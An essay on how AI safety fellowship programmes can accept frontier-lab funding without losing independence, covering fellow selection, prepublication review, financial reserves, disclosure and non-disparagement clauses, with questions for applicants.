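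METR does use large amounts of free model access from the companies it evaluates, so it still depends on them. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on the field's donors, points out that companies grant this access voluntarily and could withdraw it after a harsh finding. A training programme whose fellows use open-source models is less exposed to this risk than METR, which needs to test models before their release.

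Apollo Research has the opposite policy on payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, on the ground that evaluators should be paid for their work, as they are in older industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from those companies, and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. A programme that houses or recruits a lab's fellows for a fee could adopt the same rule against extra grants, which would stop a generous donation from making up for an underpriced contract.

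The Health Effects Institute, an American funder of air pollution research, shows that industry can pay a large share without any one company becoming indispensable. According to an older description, the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Grantee Research Project Results*, half of the institute's core funds came from the agency and half from 28 makers or sellers of vehicles and engines. If the companies paid equally, each would supply less than 2%. AI has only a few frontier labs, so a programme that raised half its budget from them would depend heavily on each.

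### Who chooses the fellows and their topics

HEI's founders designed it for sponsors who did not trust each other. Greenbaum (2022), HEI's president at the time of writing, explains in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that a 1977 law required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions, which led to "dueling, defensive science". The EPA and the industry launched HEI in 1980 to produce evidence that both could accept.

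The Health Effects Institute (HEI) lets its sponsors help set priorities in a five-year plan, but *HEI's Research and Review Processes* excludes them from selecting, overseeing or evaluating studies. One expert committee chooses projects by competition and follows their progress, and a separate committee that had no part in choosing them reviews the finished work. HEI's board appoints both committees without asking the sponsors, though the EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board itself.

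A programme director could copy most of this. The lab would comment on research priorities once a year, and the programme's own panel would admit fellows. The alternatives are to let the lab pick the fellows it pays for, which turns those places into a recruitment scheme, or to give it a vote on the panel, which is hard to refuse if the lab also supplies mentors. As an exception, HEI sometimes uses sponsors' employees on visits to the laboratories it funds, when they know the most about some part of a study.

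Lab mentors are a bigger exception, because a fellowship can't easily assign a fellow to a mentor who doesn't want them. The director could let these mentors choose from people the panel has already admitted, and reserve half of all places for projects with supervisors from outside the labs. This arrangement is failing if those places go unfilled, or if the fellowship turns away strong applicants because no lab employee wanted to supervise them. It is also a bad sign if the call for applications starts to repeat the donor's priorities.

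Independent selection costs money. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* shows that in the year to June 2025 the institute spent $4.8 million on research studies in its air pollution programme and $1.5 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them. That is 32 cents for every dollar of research, although any careful funder would have to do some of this work anyway. The final review alone cost about 8 cents per dollar of research. At that rate, reviewing the work paid for by $1.5 million of lab money would cost about $125,000, as much as three fellows' places.

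### Who may review or delay publication

If fellows use only public models and the lab gives them no confidential information, the agreement should give the lab no right to review their papers before publication. Sending the lab a courtesy copy a week ahead would let it point out errors without giving it any control.

Publication terms are harder to set for work with internal tools, because the lab has real secrets to protect. The director could accept a confidentiality check limited to named kinds of information, such as security details or unreleased products. The lab would have 14 days to object, after which the fellow could publish. A 30-day review would take up more than a third of a 12-week fellowship. A right of approval would be much worse than a review of either length, since the lab could keep an embarrassing result private without giving a reason.

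Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Most fellows are in a different position from these evaluators, but a lab's lawyers may well start from the same contract for both.

In one of its assessments, METR gave the companies only a week's notice. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR sent them a draft for information, not for approval, though it made small changes after their comments. Some details that supported the report's main claims were still removed without an explicit note to readers. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the process, including an option for a company to leave silently. So denying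 companies the right to approve a report doesn't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with them, even for an organisation that takes no lab money.

HEI requires investigators to submit a full final report and publishes both positive and negative findings, with its reviewers' commentary. A fellowship could ask for two pages on each project, including abandoned ones, and publish them a year later so that outsiders could see whether prepublication review was suppressing bad news. Long delays in that review would be an obvious warning sign, as would comments on a paper's tone from reviewers whose job is to look for secrets.

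### How long the money lasts, and how much to keep in reserve

In the example, the lab gives $125,000 a month. If the programme would need nine months to replace it, the reserve that would keep the programme at full size is

monthly gift × (months to find a replacement − months of warning)

With no notice, the reserve needs to cover nine months at $125,000 a month, or about $1.1 million. Six months' notice reduces the gap to three months and the reserve to $375,000.

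| Terms | Reserve needed |
|---|---|
| The lab can stop at any time without notice | $1,125,000 |
| The lab can stop at any time with six months' notice | $375,000 |
| Two-year commitment, with no warning about renewal | Little at first; $1,125,000 by the end of year two |
| Two-year commitment, with a decision on renewal six months before it ends | Little at first; $375,000 by the end of year two |

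A two-year commitment mostly gives the director time to save. Saving $1,125,000 over 24 months takes about $47,000 a month, and saving $375,000 takes about $16,000. The director could also start looking for a replacement funder in month 15, whatever the lab says, and would need no reserve if the search took the expected nine months. Both plans assume that the lab keeps its promise. Getting each year's money in advance is safer, because the lab then can't stop paying halfway through a cohort.

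Six months' notice is valuable to the programme because the difference between the two reserves, $750,000, would pay for almost 19 fellows. A lab that expects to renew gives up very little by promising that notice, so a refusal would suggest that the budget is less secure than it looks.

These reserves may be too small in a bad year. If AI companies lost value and other donors cut back at the same time, replacing the lab's money might take 15 months. The program would then need a reserve of $1.9 million without notice, or $1.1 million with six months' notice. But a director who is willing to shrink the next cohort needs only enough to keep promises to fellows already admitted. With two cohorts a year, the lab's share of one cohort is at most $750,000.

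Redwood Research, the AI safety nonprofit that once ran Constellation, kept working through a steep drop in revenue because it had reserves. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years, and at the 2024 rate of spending, the remainder would last more than two years. The drop in revenue may be less alarming than it looks, since a charity can record a large grant in one year and spend it over several.

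HEI has much less to fall back on. After two years of deficits, it ended June 2025 with $2.1 million free of donor restrictions, enough for about seven weeks of spending. The EPA's grants for its air pollution programme had dropped from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year. Some of that drop may be due to timing, because a new five-year award began in September, but the new award is also smaller. HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, lists it at $15 million, whereas EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) reports $25 million for 2015 to 2020. HEI's rules protect its research from its sponsors but don't guarantee their funding, so a programme that copies those rules still needs a reserve.

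The director should check the reserve against the agreement every quarter. If staff have borrowed from it for ordinary costs, or if the lab's renewal date has passed without an answer, the programme should start looking for another donor immediately.

### What to disclose

MATS publishes its conflict-of-interest policy, whistleblower policy and bylaws alongside its list of donations. Any programme could do the same with little work. The conflict-of-interest policy should cover mentors as well as the board, because a mentor employed by a donor may have more say over a fellow's work than any board member.

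Someone reading a fellow's paper is unlikely to look up an annual list, so the paper itself could state who paid for the stipend and compute, who employed the mentor, and whether a lab reviewed the draft. METR similarly promises that its assessments will disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Programmes should also add up everything a lab provides. MIT's conflict-of-interest policy (2017) counts pay, sponsored travel and shares from one company together, and tells researchers to disclose when in doubt.

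Disclosure doesn't prove that a relationship is harmless or harmful. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher advises it, partly on its rating method. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, which a captured organisation would be unlikely to do. But the essay criticises SaferAI for publishing no policy on disclosing conflicts. Readers who learned of these ties from a critic would be more suspicious than those who learned of them from SaferAI.

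The main alternative to disclosure is a confidential gift. A donor may have a decent reason to want one, such as avoiding a flood of requests, but a lab can hardly give that reason when it already advertises its own fellowships. Disclosure is failing if the lab wants to keep the amount secret or if fellows can't find out who pays them.

### Whether staff and fellows may criticise the donor

The best-known dispute about silence clauses at a frontier lab involved OpenAI's former employees. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that they could not even acknowledge the agreement existed. The exit papers also tied the promise not to criticise OpenAI to shares the employees had already earned, so speaking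 out could have been very expensive.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but admitted that its exit papers had included a provision about cancelling them. He said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel their shares. It released them from the promise "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual" and said it would drop the clause from future exit papers.

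The dispute mattered beyond OpenAI because some of its former staff had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed senior staff at government institutes and at Apollo Research, and argued that the public could hardly trust an evaluator who was legally bound not to criticise a leading lab. It asked those on the list who were not bound by such a promise to say so. The same problem would arise if a fellow signed a lifelong promise not to criticise a lab during a four-month placement there and later joined METR.

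Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, says Anthropic also promised not to enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. OpenAI later expanded its policy on raising concerns, which AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report certain dangers. Anthropic endorsed it, although The Information reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections.

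Google DeepMind's dispute is still going on. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported in November that employees were contesting contracts that restricted criticism for life. Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, but the researchers also wanted the old agreements changed. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among staff in London. Removing a clause is better than promising not to enforce it, because a cautious person may still obey the clause and later managers could decide to enforce it.

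These disputes concern employees, but a fellow may work for an intermediary or for nobody, so protections written for employees may not apply. The programme's agreement with the lab should state that staff and fellows may criticise the donor publicly, and that the lab can't withhold promised money because they did. If the agreement doesn't mention criticism, the lab can't sue anyone for it, but fellows will have to guess what they can safely say. A mutual non-disparagement clause would still silence the fellows, though it sounds fairer than a one-sided one.

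Confidentiality is a separate matter, because a fellow who keeps a secret about an unreleased model can still argue that the company is reckless. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public to shared with only a few people, which METR assigns based on how sensitive the information is.

The clause is failing if people seek the lab's approval before posting their opinions, or if the director asks a fellow to soften a criticism shortly before the grant comes up for renewal. People outside the programme might never see this happen, so the programme should ask departing fellows about it in an anonymous survey that someone other than the director reads.

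### When the terms cost more than they are worth

A lab may respond to these demands by giving less or withdrawing. In the example, the whole $1.5 million pays for about 37 places a year. If insisting on every term carries a one-in-five chance of losing all the money, the expected loss is between seven and eight places a year. The director can reduce that loss by deciding beforehand which terms to concede first. I would give up a two-year commitment before six months' notice, and both before control of admissions or the freedom to criticise, because savings can protect the fellowship if a donor leaves but can't make up for fellows keeping quiet.

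The case for refusing all lab money is strongest for organisations that judge the labs. A flat refusal is easy to explain, and nobody has to check whether each gift came with suitable terms. An organisation that refuses can still be well funded. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But METR is unusually well known, and a new training programme that refused the $1.5 million might train 37 fewer people. Refusal also doesn't cut every tie to the labs. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded what is now Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that these ties had influenced Coefficient's grants.

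There is also a reasonable case for taking lab money without special terms. A gift with no contract gives the lab no right to review papers or choose fellows, whereas negotiating terms brings in lawyers who may ask for both. No frontier lab is known to have punished a training programme for criticism. For $35,000 of API credits, a programme should probably just thank the lab and list the gift. The case is much weaker when the lab provides a quarter of the annual budget, because the lab can then do serious harm by withdrawing its money, even if it never asks for anything.

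### Advice for a philanthropic funder

A philanthropist can do the most good by paying for work that labs have little reason to support, such as research on whether they keep their safety promises, and theoretical work that may take years to produce results. *The case for independent AI safety funding* adds that researchers outside the labs may be more comfortable disagreeing with them. Tools that a lab is likely to build anyway are a poorer use of the money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes Coordinal Research, an independent platform whose safety tools lost their purpose when frontier labs shipped similar features.

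Reserves are another good use of philanthropic money. A grant of $375,000 would let the programme in the example accept $1.5 million a year from a lab that could end its funding on six months' notice, without cutting places to build its own reserve. A funder could also keep one emergency pool for several programmes, which would need less money than separate reserves as long as the programmes didn't all lose their donors at once. A slump in AI shares could cause that, so the pool should hold cash rather than a pledge backed by those shares.

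Philanthropists should accept the same terms they want for labs. Coordinal's founder complained of six-month grant cycles with no contact from the funder in between, which left him spending his own savings. A funder that wants programmes to be independent of labs should tell each programme early whether it will renew the grant, and promise that for two years it won't cut the grant merely because a lab has started to give.

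### Questions for an applicant

An applicant can't usually rewrite a fellowship contract, but these questions are worth asking before signing one:

- Who will employ me, and who pays the stipend? If the answers differ, which of them can end my placement?
- Who owns my code and data, and can I keep using them after I leave?
- Who may read my paper before publication, what may they remove, and when does their time run out?
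- Does any promise of silence continue after the fellowship, and am I allowed to tell people that I signed it?
- Does the lab's whistleblower policy cover fellows, or only employees?
- If my mentor leaves or the lab closes the team, will I still be paid until the agreed date?
- How many projects in the last cohort ended without a publication, and why?

The answers should be in writing and come from the organisation that will issue the contract. A mentor may sincerely believe that a fellow will be free to publish but have no authority to promise it. Former fellows, particularly those whose projects were never published, are the best people to ask about the last question.

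An applicant need not refuse an offer because of one poor answer. A two-week confidentiality check is worth accepting for four months with a good mentor, and someone with no other offer may reasonably accept a longer check. A lifelong ban on criticizing the lab is more serious because it would still apply after the fellow moved to another job, perhaps one that involved judging the lab.
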